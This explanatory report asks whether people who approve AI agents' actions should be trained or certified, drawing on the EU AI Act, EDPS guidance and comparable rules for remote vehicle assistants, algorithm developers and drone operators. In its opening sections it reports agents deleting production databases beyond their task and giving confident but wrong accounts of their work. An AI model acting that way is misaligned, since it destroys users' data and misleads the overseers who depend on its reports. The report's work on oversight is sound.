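# Should People Who Approve Autonomous AI Actions Be Trained or Certified?

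## What does approving an AI agent's action involve, and what would qualify someone to do it?

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task through a series of actions, such as running commands, editing files, sending messages or spending money. Many agents stop to ask a person for permission before taking a risky action. That person is the approver, and the agent's request is an approval prompt. Approvers are one kind of overseer, a term for anyone assigned to watch, correct or stop an AI system.

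Few people who approve AI agents' actions sought out the role. Anyone who installs a coding agent becomes an approver when the first approval prompt appears. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) points out that the same person usually also wants the task finished. Whether an employer or the law should require a qualification first depends on what the job involves.

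### One request, from proposal to decision

Suppose a company asks an agent to tidy its customer database. The agent looks through the tables, concludes that some records belong to expired trial accounts, and writes a command to delete them. The software around the agent holds the command and displays an approval prompt.

Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, uses this format. The sample prompt in Anthropic's documentation shows a short description ("Run the test suite"), the command, and a menu. The user can allow the command, allow it and stop being asked about commands of that pattern, allow it and hand later decisions to an automatic check, or refuse. For the database, the approver would see something like "Remove expired trial accounts" above a line of code.

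If the approver allows the command, it runs. If they refuse and type a reason, the agent receives the reason and continues, and may try another approach. If they refuse without giving a reason, the agent normally stops. The "don't ask again" option has the most lasting effect, because for commands like this it usually saves a rule that also applies to future sessions on the same project.

The description and code on the approver's screen may not show whether the command will reach the live database or a test copy, how many records match, whether some "expired" customers have since paid, or whether a backup exists. The approver also has little chance to reconsider. According to the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an agent that had misread a routine task deleted a rental-software company's data in nine seconds and caused a 30-hour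 outage.

A bad action can look fine to someone who knows the work. In *How I Dropped Our Production Database* (alexeyondata), the engineer Alexey Grigorev describes having an agent clean up duplicate cloud resources in February 2026. The agent said it would instead run one command to destroy everything a configuration tool had created, since this would be cleaner than deleting items separately. That "looked logical", and Grigorev did not stop it. But the agent had loaded an older file listing what the tool managed, and the list included a live course platform with two and a half years of student work. Fortune (2026) traced the loss to a small setup mistake on a new laptop.

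Grigorev's account mentions no approval prompt for that command, so this was not strictly a failed approval, but it required the same kind of judgement. He could recognise a visible problem, because earlier that evening he had noticed a suspiciously long list of new resources and stopped the agent. Later, he did not notice that the file had changed.

### What a sound decision needs

An approver needs to know the task well enough to say what the right action would be. For the deletion, that means knowing what counts as an expired account and what else depends on those records.

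An excellent database administrator may still not know how agents fail. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers, who described agents that drifted off task in long sessions and gave confident but wrong reasons for what they had done. Several developers treated an agent's plan as an accurate account of its work. *Waypoint* (2026), which presents a planning tool for coding agents, points out that a reviewer can see from a list of steps what the agent intends to do, but not which steps rest on guesses.

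For that reason the approver also needs information that does not come from the agent, such as a count of the matching records or a direct check of which database the command will reach. Checking takes time, and one practitioner in *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) said that having to click something every ten seconds defeats the point of working faster.

Finally, an approver needs the authority to refuse and the willingness to use it. An employee whose manager counts finished tasks has a reason to approve. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), a framework that grew out of a research seminar, makes a similar division. Overseers must have the relevant information, notice it and interpret it correctly, and they must then be able to intervene in a way that is feasible in the circumstances.

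Employers can train approvers in the two kinds of knowledge or hire people who already have them, but training cannot supply time, independent information or authority, which depend on the employer and the software. A certified approver who sees only the agent's own description of an action, and has forty more prompts waiting, still lacks the time and independent information needed to judge it.

People's judgments of their own competence may be unreliable. Of the 115 practitioners whom Salerno and colleagues surveyed, 73% believed they fully understood what their agents did, but 62.6% sometimes doubted agents' claims about what they were doing. Almost half of the 18 people the team interviewed at length described partial understanding or none. The two groups differ, so the gap between them is weak evidence by itself, but it gives some reason to prefer a test to self-assessment.

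### Approving one action and supervising many agents

Approving each action is only one way to oversee an agent. The developers studied by Dhanorkar and colleagues also set limits before the agent started, planned the work with it, and reviewed the results. They rarely watched an agent while it ran. When they stepped in, they tended to rely on rough cues such as an unusually long run. Some found that a derailed agent would not return to the task, so they stopped it and started again.

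Someone supervising many agents at once depends heavily on such cues. The supervisor may never see most individual actions, and has to notice which agent needs attention, work out what it has been doing, and take control. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees said that you "can't really perceive" what an agent's sub-agents are doing. A supervisor's skills overlap with an approver's, but an exam that presents one command at a time would test only some of them, so supervisors would need something closer to a simulator.

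The division between the two jobs is changing. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that, for most individual and team subscribers, an automated classifier now reviews actions and blocks the risky ones. Claude Code returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. People using this mode answer fewer prompts, but the ones they do answer are probably harder.

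### Why rare harm makes the job hard

Two human tendencies make it harder to approve actions well. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when available evidence contradicts it, and it can affect even the first decision of the day. Approval fatigue is the decline in attention as approval prompts repeat. Of the 107 practitioners who answered Salerno and colleagues' questions about permission requests, 47.7% said they read them carefully, 20.6% said they approved by default, and a third said they had become less careful over time. Approvers might check a deletion more carefully than the average request, since 76.6% reported looking harder at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges. All of these figures are self-reported and probably overstate how careful people are.

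An approver's results depend on three numbers. The catch rate is the share of harmful actions the approver stops. The false alarm rate is the share of harmless actions the approver refuses. The base rate, which the approver does not control, is the share of reviewed actions that are harmful.

If an approver reviews 10,000 requests, of which 5 are harmful, and catches 20% of the harmful ones while refusing 3% of the harmless ones, they will stop 1 harmful action, let 4 through, and refuse about 300 harmless requests. Only about one refusal in 300 prevents harm, so colleagues whose work is delayed may reasonably see the approver as a nuisance. Raising the catch rate to 60% would stop 3 harmful actions. The share of harmful requests is an assumption, but the other two figures are plausible. Anthropic measured a catch rate of 13.6% in a controlled test, and Claude Code users refuse 3% of permission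 prompts.

Overall accuracy is nearly useless for judging approvers, because someone who approves everything without reading is right 99.95% of the time, compared with 97% for the approver in the example. Practice on the job may not help much. At 100 prompts a day, a harmful one appears about once in 20 working days, and the approver may never learn about the ones they let through.

A higher catch rate can also come from two quite different changes. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of AI systems in the overseer's role, draws the distinction with signal detection theory, the standard mathematics of spotting something against a noisy background. A judge may become better at telling flawed work from sound work, or may simply become more suspicious. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) gives the formula for the ability to tell them apart, called sensitivity:

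d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false alarm rate)

Here z converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve. The approver in the example has a d′ of about 1.04. Reaching a 60% catch rate with the false alarm rate still at 3% requires a d′ of about 2.13, a large improvement. An approver whose d′ stays at 1.04 can reach 60% only by refusing far more actions, including ones that should be approved.

| Approver | Catch rate | False alarm rate | Harmful actions stopped (of 5) | Harmless actions refused (of 9,995) | Decisions correct |
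|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 0% | 0% | 0 | 0 | 99.95% |
| Starting example | 20% | 3% | 1 | about 300 | 97.0% |
| Better at telling harm apart | 60% | 3% | 3 | about 300 | 97.0% |
| Only more suspicious | 60% | 21.6% | 3 | about 2,160 | 78.4% |

A course that teaches people to be wary could produce the results in the bottom row, and it would count as a success in an evaluation that reported only catch rates.

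Sometimes, though, an approver should be more suspicious. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* also explains when a reviewer should refuse, given how common harmful requests are and how bad each kind of mistake is. If there are 1,999 harmless requests for every harmful one, and a missed harm is 100 times as bad as a needless refusal, the approver should refuse only when the evidence fits a harmful action about 20 times better than a harmless one. If a missed harm is 2,000 times as bad, the approver should refuse when the evidence fits a harmful action even slightly better. Both thresholds take into account only the consequences of mistakes. Deleting a live customer database may well belong in the second category, while clearing a test copy almost never does, so the same person should be more cautious with some prompts than with others.

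### From a briefing to a licence

Possible requirements form a ladder. The rungs differ in who sets the standard, who checks it, and what a failure costs the person.

| Requirement | Who sets it | Who checks it | What happens on failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Briefing: a short account of the agent and its risks | Employer or maker of the agent | Often nobody, beyond a record of attendance | The person repeats it and usually keeps approving |
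| Employer training: a course with practice | Employer | Manager or internal auditor | More training, or a different role |
| Competence test: sorting harmful from harmless requests to a set standard | Employer, client or outside examiner | Whoever marks the test | No right to approve until the person passes |
| Certificate: a body's statement that the person has met a standard | Professional or standards body | That body's examiners | No certificate, though the person may still approve unless an employer or client insists on one |
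| Licence: legal permission to do the work | Legislature or regulator | Regulator, or examiners it appoints | The person may not lawfully approve, and the regulator can suspend or withdraw a licence |

For the lower rungs, Mitchell and colleagues suggest regular practice at the underlying task without AI help, lessons on which errors to expect, and training in how to notice when one's own attention is flagging. They also propose a form of seeded test, which plants known errors in an agent's output. An approver who missed one would get a break, a change of duties or retraining. They acknowledge that such checks are a kind of workplace surveillance, and that people may learn to pass them while neglecting the work itself.

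A higher level of qualification does not necessarily involve a harder test. A certificate may require only a day's attendance, while an employer's own test might use realistic prompts and fail half the candidates. Credentialism, which means demanding a qualification that does not improve how the work is done, can occur at any level. Existing law does not settle which level to choose. The EU AI Act requires organisations that use high-risk AI systems to assign competent people to oversee them, but it does not prescribe a particular certificate or licence.

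Employer training would also miss people like Grigorev, who was working on his own projects. Only the agent's maker or the law could impose a requirement on someone in that position, and the law would then have to cover anyone who runs an agent on a laptop.

In the worked example, raising the catch rate from 20% to 60% stops two more harmful actions in every 10,000 requests. That could justify a great deal of training if the two actions would have been disasters, but hardly even a briefing if they would only have spoiled test files. For any rung of the ladder, we therefore need to know whether it improves the decisions people make at the prompt, and whether something cheaper, such as a backup that makes the deletion reversible, would do more.

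## What does the EU AI Act require of human overseers?

The EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, places its human oversight duties on organisations. The provider, which develops an AI system and markets it under its own name, must build it so that people can oversee it. The deployer, which uses the system, must assign suitable people to oversee it. The Act does not require overseers to pass an exam or hold a qualification.

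The two articles of the 2024 Act that deal most directly with overseers, Articles 14 and 26, do not apply yet. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act with effect from 27 July 2026 and postponed its strictest duties. A weaker duty in Article 4 already applies, and it may remain the only one for many people who approve agents' actions. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) sets out the new timetable, and the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) gives the date for Article 4.

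| Rule | Who must act | Which systems | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 4 | Providers and deployers | AI systems in general | 2 February 2025, with weaker wording since 27 July 2026 |
| Article 14 | Providers | High-risk systems | 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring; 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
| Article 26(2) | Deployers | High-risk systems | The same two dates |

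Some older systems may never come under the high-risk rules. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), the Act exempts systems already on the market by a cut-off date unless their design later changes significantly. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change.

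### What the provider must build

The Omnibus did not amend Article 14. The European Commission's *Article 14* page, which shows the law as of 27 July 2026, marks no amendments. Providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from foreseeable misuse. The oversight measures must match the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. A provider can build them into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both.

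Take an agent that screens job applications and sends rejections, which would normally count as high-risk because it affects who gets a job. Before it sends a batch of 200 rejections, it asks a recruiter for permission. Article 14(4) lists five things that the provider must enable the recruiter to do:

1. Understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it well enough to notice anomalies. The recruiter might need to know that it often misreads CVs with career breaks.
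2. Remain aware of the risk of automation bias.
3. Interpret the output correctly, for example by knowing whether a score of 60 is a percentage or a rank.
4. Decide not to use the output, or override or reverse it.
5. Intervene, or stop the system so that it halts in a safe state. Halting halfway through the batch with no record of who has received a rejection would not be safe.

The provider must provide all this only "as appropriate and proportionate", so a simple system may need much less than a complex one. The list covers knowledge of the system and the power to refuse, but not time for oversight or knowledge of recruitment itself. The deployer can secure that knowledge of recruitment only through its choice of overseer.

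Article 14 also does not generally require approval prompts. A provider could try to satisfy it with a monitoring screen and a stop button. That suits a system that makes recommendations for a person to act on, but an agent's output is often the action itself. The recruiter can correct a score tomorrow but cannot unsend a rejection, and nobody would have reached a stop button during the nine-second deletion at PocketOS. An overseer can really override a fast, irreversible action only by refusing it beforehand. There is therefore a good argument that "effective" oversight of agents that take such actions requires approval in advance, but the text leaves that judgement to the provider in the first instance.

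### Two people for a biometric match

Article 14(5) requires approval before action for one kind of system, remote biometric identification. These systems compare people's faces or other bodily features, typically at a distance, with a reference database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people "with the necessary competence, training and authority" have separately verified and confirmed it.

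The word "separately" matters because a second reviewer catches more of the first one's mistakes when the two judge independently. Suppose each reviewer rejects 60% of false matches and their mistakes are unrelated. Both will miss a false match 16% of the time (0.4 × 0.4), so together they stop 84%. If each also wrongly rejects 3% of true matches, the pair rejects about 6% of them. The gain shrinks if the second reviewer knows the first one's verdict, or if the same blurred photograph misleads both. The Act sets no catch rate for either reviewer, and it relies on training to improve face matching, though whether training does so is an empirical question.

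The two-person rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law. Police looking for a suspect in a moving crowd, for example, may not have time for a second reviewer. But a false match can lead to an arrest or a refusal at the border, so the exception can remove the second check where a mistake would do the most harm. Police still may not make a decision with adverse legal effects on someone based solely on the system's output, so at least one person must be involved.

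### What the deployer must provide

Article 26(2), the Act's main rule about who the overseers should be, requires deployers to choose people who have the necessary "competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support" (European Commission, *Article 26*). Lewis Silkin confirms that this duty remains in place after the 2026 amendment.

The article lists competence and training separately. On a literal reading, a recruiter who has taken a course but still cannot recognise an unfair rejection does not qualify, and neither does an excellent recruiter with no training. Authority means the recruiter can refuse the batch. The article does not define support, which could reasonably include time, technical help and a colleague to consult.

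Article 26(2) requires overseers to have the "necessary" competence and training but doesn't define how much is necessary. Articles 14 and 26 require no exam, certificate or licence for overseers, and they set no minimum training hours or catch rate. On the scale from briefing to licence, Article 26(2) therefore falls at employer training, though a regulator could object that a particular overseer was not competent. A deployer that runs seeded tests every month and one that shows slides once a year could both argue that they comply.

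Deployers must also follow the provider's instructions for use, though Article 26(3) leaves them free to organise their own resources when carrying out the oversight measures the provider specifies. In practice, the instructions may determine what training overseers receive. If a provider's manual calls for overseers with recruitment experience and two hours of practice on known failures, a deployer that ignored it would have trouble defending its choice of overseer.

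There is a reasonable case for such loose wording, because the same sentence has to cover someone checking exam grades and someone watching software that helps to run a power grid, and no single test would suit both. But deployers cannot know in advance whether they have done enough, and a careless one has room to do very little.

Article 26 requires deployers to monitor the system, suspend it if they have reason to think it presents a risk, and keep the logs under their control for at least six months. Depending on what the system records, these logs might help measure oversight by showing how often an overseer refuses an action and how long each decision takes. The logs alone would not be enough to calculate the share of harmful actions an overseer catches, because an ordinary log does not label the harmful actions that the overseer let through.

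### Article 4 before and after the amendment

Article 4 concerns AI literacy, which the Act defines as the skills, knowledge and understanding needed to deploy AI in an informed way and to be aware of its opportunities, risks and possible harms. The duty covers staff and anyone else who operates or uses AI systems on the organisation's behalf, so it includes an employee who approves a coding agent's commands.

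Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the old and new wording of the Act's AI literacy requirement. Until July 2026, providers and deployers had to take measures "to ensure, to their best extent, a sufficient level of AI literacy". Now they must take measures "to support the development of AI literacy", but they need not guarantee any specific level for any individual. Under both versions, they must take account of people's existing knowledge and the context of use. An employer should therefore still prepare someone who approves database deletions differently from someone who uses a chatbot to draft letters.

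Suppose an employer trains its approvers, then plants ten harmful commands among their prompts, and the approvers allow eight. Under the old wording, a regulator could have argued that their literacy was insufficient, but even that duty was fairly soft because the employer could have replied that it had done its best. Under the new wording, the poor result is not in itself a breach if the training was a genuine attempt to help. Lewis Silkin expects organisations to document training and awareness programmes, but does not expect them to certify individual competence.

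The change removes an uncertainty, since nobody had defined "sufficient" and a small firm could not tell when it had reached that level. It also removes the only words in Article 4 about what people knew at the end of the training, though employers may still set a test. The amendment also requires the Commission to publish practical examples of compliance and the European Artificial Intelligence Board, which brings together the member states, to adopt recommendations that include common objectives. These could eventually give employers a shared idea of what an approver should know, but the law would still require employers only to make an effort.

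### Which approvers have only Article 4

An AI system can be high-risk under the Act because it is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, that needs an outside body's assessment before sale. It can also be high-risk because its use is on the Act's list, which covers areas that the law firm Arthur Cox summarises as biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and asylum, and justice and democratic processes. Not every system in these areas is high-risk. Freshfields, another law firm, identifies a common principle in the Commission's examples of listed uses: AI is high-risk when it materially influences decisions about individuals, such as who gets a job, a loan or a benefit.

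An agent sold for running software tests, cleaning up expired trial accounts or paying suppliers' invoices would normally fall outside both groups. The classification depends mainly on a system's purpose, and much less on its permissions or how quickly it could cause damage. A coding agent that can erase a company's database may therefore fall outside the high-risk rules that apply to a simple program for ranking job applicants. Laux and Ruschemeier's *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025), a legal analysis, cites a 2021 Commission assessment that 5–15% of AI systems on the EU market are high-risk. Coding agents were not yet in common use when that assessment was made.

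The high-risk category could expand to cover many more agents, because many are general-purpose products. Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, a system would qualify as high-risk if its provider presented it as broadly applicable without consistently excluding high-risk uses. Excluding those uses in the terms of service would not be enough if the advertising promoted them. The law firm Hogan Lovells calls this a very significant expansion and warns that it could bring both providers and deployers of agents under the high-risk requirements. On that reading, a company that used a broadly marketed agent only to tidy its database might have to find competent, trained overseers under Article 26(2). Providers could avoid the high-risk classification by clearly excluding high-risk uses in all their materials. A customer who then repurposed the agent for hiring could take on the provider's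 duties.

Under the draft guidelines quoted in Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system* (2026), a system is not exempt from the high-risk category simply because it has "a requirement for human involvement". A provider can still claim an exemption under Article 6(3) if a system on the high-risk list poses no significant risk, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task.

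Even the AI literacy duty in Article 4 does not cover some approvers. The Act imposes no duties on people who use AI for purely personal, non-professional purposes. It also exempts systems released under free and open-source licences unless they are high-risk or fall under its rules on prohibited practices or transparency. On a literal reading, a firm that runs an ordinary open-source coding agent has no literacy duty for that agent. A self-employed developer who uses an agent for work is a deployer, but Article 4 concerns "staff and other persons", so it is hard to see what it adds for someone who works alone.

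### Who is responsible for automation bias

Laux and Ruschemeier believe that the Act is the first EU law to name a cognitive bias. The only one it names is automation bias, and Article 14 requires providers to help overseers stay aware of it. But the bias occurs in the deployer's workplace. The causes they take from the psychological literature include tiredness, workload, task complexity, the user's training and whether the user is accountable for the outcome. A provider can change the interface and the instructions, but it cannot reduce a recruiter's workload or let a tired recruiter stop for the day.

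Laux and Ruschemeier propose closing this gap by reading the two articles together. They argue that if lawmakers thought automation bias important enough to name, the "necessary" training and support in Article 26(2) should include measures against it, at least where the deployer controls the causes. This interpretation is plausible, but a deployer could answer that Article 26 never mentions the bias and that Article 26(3) lets deployers decide how to organise oversight. Neither duty applies yet, so no court can have settled the point.

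Laux and Ruschemeier also expect some providers to assume that they only have to notify overseers. A sentence in the manual warning that people tend to trust machines too much would arguably "enable" awareness. Laux and Ruschemeier reject this reading because Article 14 requires oversight to be effective, and a provider that never checks whether its warning works cannot know whether the oversight is effective. Their argument has force, but Article 14 is worded in terms of what overseers can do, and a provider could insist that it has no control over what they actually do.

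A breach would be hard to prove under either reading. One bad approval does not show automation bias, since careful people also make mistakes. Showing bias normally takes many decisions, and re-creating the workplace as an experiment would probably cost too much. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on expert witnesses, who could examine what the overseers had been told and check time stamps for signs of inattention. Time stamps showing that an overseer approved two hundred rejections in four seconds would be fairly persuasive evidence.

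Sometimes nobody can say what the right decision was. In an example that Laux and Ruschemeier borrow from earlier research, a provider sets a fairness threshold that requires women to be selected at no less than 80% of the men's rate. The system picks three of ten women and four of ten men, so the women's rate is 75% of the men's. Selecting one more woman would have met the threshold, and an overseer might reasonably judge the process fair. An approver who accepted the list may have deferred to the system or may have thought it through. Many agent actions are easier to judge. For example, records usually show whether a deleted account belonged to a paying customer.

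A duty aimed at one bias can also push people toward the opposite one. Providers might protect themselves by designing systems that encourage doubt, and the needless refusals that follow would harm deployers and the applicants whom the system had assessed correctly. Overseers would distrust the system more without getting better at spotting its errors. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the Act may tolerate needless refusals because they at least leave the decision with a person. They propose that the technical standards under the Act refer to current research on how people work with AI, so that the duty would cover other biases and change as the evidence does.

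Article 14 does not cover everyone who checks AI output. One of the exemptions in Article 6(3) depends on "proper human review", but the Act sets no standard for the reviewer. The provider decides for itself whether the exemption applies, though it must document its assessment and authorities can ask to see it.

The other gap involves the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, which restricts decisions based solely on automated processing. In a case about the German credit-scoring company SCHUFA, the EU's highest court considered whether an automated score had decisively determined a decision that a person at the bank formally made. Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that a deployer could meet both oversight articles and still be making automated decisions under the GDPR. A bank would still face the GDPR's restriction if its trained loan officer always followed the score.

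### What the European Data Protection Supervisor recommends

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) oversees how EU institutions handle personal data. The recommendations in its *TechDispatch on human oversight of automated decision-making* (2025) give a fuller picture of what "necessary" training and support might involve. The paper offers no legal interpretation, so these recommendations are not binding. It covers automated decisions generally, including those made without AI.

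Its list of training contents is quite practical. Overseers should learn:

- how the system works and where its limits lie
- what its typical failures look like and how to respond to them
- which procedures to follow, and which tools let them take back control
- what their review is for, including whether a missed problem or a false alarm would do more harm
- how to judge a decision when there is no objectively right answer

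The training should also suit people with different levels of experience. For specialist tasks, such as reading medical scans, the EDPS adds that effective oversight may require expertise in the field.

Much of the rest concerns working conditions. Organisations should give overseers enough time, stable jobs and the freedom to override the system without fearing the consequences. As evidence, the EDPS cites experiments that the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's research service, ran with 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending. They were no more likely to follow a fair system's recommendations than an unfair one's, and they tended to put the company's interests ahead of fairness.

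The EDPS also recommends regular external audits of how oversight works in practice. One such audit found that Spanish police followed the recommendations of VioGén, a system for assessing the risk of domestic violence, in 95% of cases. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing which cases the officers overrode. If the system was right 95% of the time, they might have been excellent overseers or might have stopped thinking. To keep attention from fading, the EDPS suggests simulated anomalies, which are a form of seeded test, and a second reviewer for critical decisions. These proposals go well beyond a briefing, but the external audits assess the organisation, and individual overseers face no external exam.

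### The unfinished standard and guidance

More precise requirements may come from harmonised standards, which are technical documents that the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC write at the European Commission's request. The law presumes that a system that conforms to one of these standards meets the corresponding requirements. The Commission's *General FAQ* lists human oversight among the subjects requested. According to the European Parliament, the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and the missing standards were one reason for postponing the high-risk duties. The first standard, on providers' quality management, appeared in October 2026. The others, including the one on oversight, were still in development.

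In August 2026, the German standards body DIN published a draft on oversight as part 3 of its *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), with public comments open until 7 October. Its contents list includes clauses on reaction time, overload, and cases where a person cannot technically intervene in real time, all of which matter for agents. It also includes clauses on testing for automation bias and on training material for overseers. The only heading that mentions competency requirements is in the section on remote biometric identification. DIN describes the document as mainly for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service, so it may affect an approver's training chiefly through the provider's materials.

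The Commission's guidance does not yet cover this subject either. Its draft guidelines deal only with which systems are high-risk, and the Commission has promised separate guidelines on the duties of providers and deployers. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026) reports that the Commission plans to adopt the final classification guidelines by the end of 2026. They will not be binding. Some national authorities have issued their own advice in the meantime. For example, Spain's AI supervision agency, AESIA, has published a *Human oversight guideline* (2025), which it describes as provisional until the standards are ready.

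If EU rules ever define what a competent overseer must be able to do, a standards committee may well write the definition, and its work attracts far less public attention than a parliament's. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reports that Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho raised the transparency of this process with the Commission on 27 November 2026.

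## What qualifications do other rules demand of people who supervise automated systems?

The EU AI Act does not define how much competence an overseer needs. Regulators of one kind of machine or decision have often had to be more specific. Some require the individual to pass an exam or obtain a permit. Others make the organisation train its own staff and take responsibility for them. A few reserve the decision for people who already hold a professional licence, such as doctors.

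Most of these rules predate AI agents or concern quite different machines, and none sets an entry requirement for an office worker who approves an agent's commands. The closest job is probably that of a remote assistant who responds to queries from driverless cars.

### Remote drivers and remote assistants in California

When a driverless car meets something it cannot handle, such as a lorry unloading across its lane, it can send a request for help to a person in an office. California's rules distinguish between remote drivers and remote assistants. A remote driver does some or all of the driving in real time. A remote assistant gives the car information, advice or a new goal, and the car continues to drive itself. The assistant might tell the car it may go around the lorry, much as an approver tells an agent it may run a command.

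California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted rules for both jobs on 28 April 2026. The conditions below come from the article on testing cars on public roads.

| Condition | Remote driver | Remote assistant |
|---|---|---|
| State permit | Required | Not required |
| Driver's licence | Valid for the past three years, with any endorsement the vehicle needs | Valid |
| Driving record | No more than one violation point, no at-fault crash that injured or killed someone, no drink- or drug-driving conviction in ten years | No condition |
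| Training and assessment | The driving system, escalation procedures, the remote tools and the specific type of task | The same subjects, and the specific type of request |
| Fatigue | Manufacturer must describe how it assesses and reduces the risk | No condition |
| Limit on working hours | Heavy commercial vehicles only | No condition |

The permit mostly adds a check on the person's driving history. For both jobs, the manufacturer trains people and assesses whether they can handle the requests they will receive. The assessment must allow a "sufficient evaluation" of their readiness, but the rules set no pass mark. Manufacturers must send the DMV a new course outline within ten business days of any material change, so the state can see what the course covers, but not necessarily how many people fail.

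Certification applies to one type of task or request at a time. An assistant qualified to guide cars around blocked lanes must complete the training for any other type of request before answering it. The manufacturer must keep a current list of which tasks and requests each assistant may handle. An employer could easily do the same for AI agents by letting one person approve deletions in test databases and another approve changes to live customer records.

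The DMV originally planned to require permits for assistants too. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* says the department dropped the idea because the permit exists to help the state monitor driving records, and assistants don't drive. The department also says that assistants join and leave companies often, so requiring a permit for each of them would burden the industry unnecessarily. A press release, California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), still mentions permitting requirements for "remote drivers and assistants", but the adopted text requires a permit only for drivers.

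The point about driving records is sound, since a clean record is weak evidence that someone will give good advice to a car that needs help. It supports using a different test for assistants, which the rules do require, although the manufacturer runs it. The argument from staff turnover is weaker. High turnover makes permits expensive, but it also means that many assistants are new to the job, when an outside check would be most useful.

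Even the driver's licence requirement is fairly loose. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a legislative briefing, reports that the DMV accepts licences from other countries, so remote staff can work abroad. Someone could therefore advise a car in San Francisco without ever having driven in California, and the manufacturer's course would have to make up for that inexperience.

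The same briefing describes a failure that better-qualified staff could not have fixed. During a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, cars belonging to the robotaxi company Waymo stopped 1,593 times for two minutes or more. City dispatchers called the company 31 times to have cars moved, and one call stayed on hold for 53 minutes. More remote staff might have shortened that wait.

California responded by regulating the working arrangements as well as the people. Since July 2026, manufacturers have had to answer emergency officials' calls within 30 seconds, using staff who know what the car is doing. They must also tell the DMV how they set the number of assistants available at a given time. An office that uses AI agents could similarly work out how many prompts can arrive in an hour and how many people are free to read them.

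The rules cover fatigue in less detail. Remote drivers of heavy commercial vehicles may drive for up to 11 hours within a 14-hour shift, but remote drivers of ordinary cars have no such limit. The duty to describe fatigue risks applies to remote drivers but not to assistants. This omission is odd if assistants answer short requests all day, since they could develop approval fatigue too.

### An exam for people behind trading algorithms

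US brokerage firms have a longer history of letting software act without approval. In 2015, a person who placed trades by hand had to register as a trader, but someone who designed a program to place the same trades might not. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates these firms day to day, said that year it was concerned that some of these designers "may lack adequate knowledge" of the rules, and that it wanted them to be trained and accountable.

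FINRA proposed that the people responsible for automated trading programs pass an exam and register. The proposal covered programs that send orders or execute trades "without material intervention by any person", according to the notice from the SEC, the federal securities regulator that must approve FINRA's rules. No one approves such a program's orders before they reach the market, so the rule tries to ensure that the people responsible for the program know what it may lawfully do.

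The SEC approved the change in 2016, and the trader category is now part of FINRA's *1220. Registration Categories*. It applies to anyone primarily responsible for designing, developing or significantly modifying a trading algorithm, and to anyone who supervises or directs that work from day to day. FINRA did not want to register everyone who works on an algorithm. The National Law Review quotes an example in which one person decides the strategy, writes the code and controls later changes, and only that person has to register.

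The rule covers people who supervise the development of an algorithm, but it does not obviously cover someone whose only task is to watch the finished program and stop it if necessary. That person might still have to register for another reason, for instance because they also trade.

The exam covers basic obligations under securities law, and people who pass must then take continuing education, the National Law Review reported when the SEC approved the rule. Passing the exam might show that a developer knows which kinds of orders count as market manipulation, but it gives little evidence that the developer would notice a program sending the wrong orders.

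For AI agents, FINRA's rule is more useful as a guide to whom an employer should test. Someone who chooses "don't ask again" at an approval prompt, or who writes the list of commands an agent may run without approval, makes a decision that governs hundreds of later actions. By FINRA's reasoning, training that person should take priority over training a colleague who approves one command at a time. Firms can identify the people who make these broader decisions, and there are far fewer of them than people who approve single commands.

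FINRA could add the requirement fairly easily because the exams and the register already existed and it had power over the firms and their staff. Most offices that use AI agents have no equivalent regulator, so a government copying the rule would have to create one first.

### Drones: from a pilot's certificate to a company's responsibility

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, may be about to move in the opposite direction. Its present rules for most commercial drones, known as Part 107, depend on an individual pilot, who must hold a remote pilot certificate. The certificate requires a written test on subjects such as airspace, weather and emergency procedures, but no flying test. Holders must complete refresher training every two years. The pilot or a team of observers must normally keep the drone in sight, unless the FAA grants a waiver.

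In August 2025 the FAA proposed a separate set of rules, Part 108, for routine drone flights beyond the pilot's sight. *Beyond Line of Sight*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, explains that staff would not need a traditional pilot's certificate under the proposal. Instead, the company operating the drones would become responsible for training its staff. It would also have to employ an operations supervisor, who oversees safety as a whole, and flight coordinators, who monitor individual flights.

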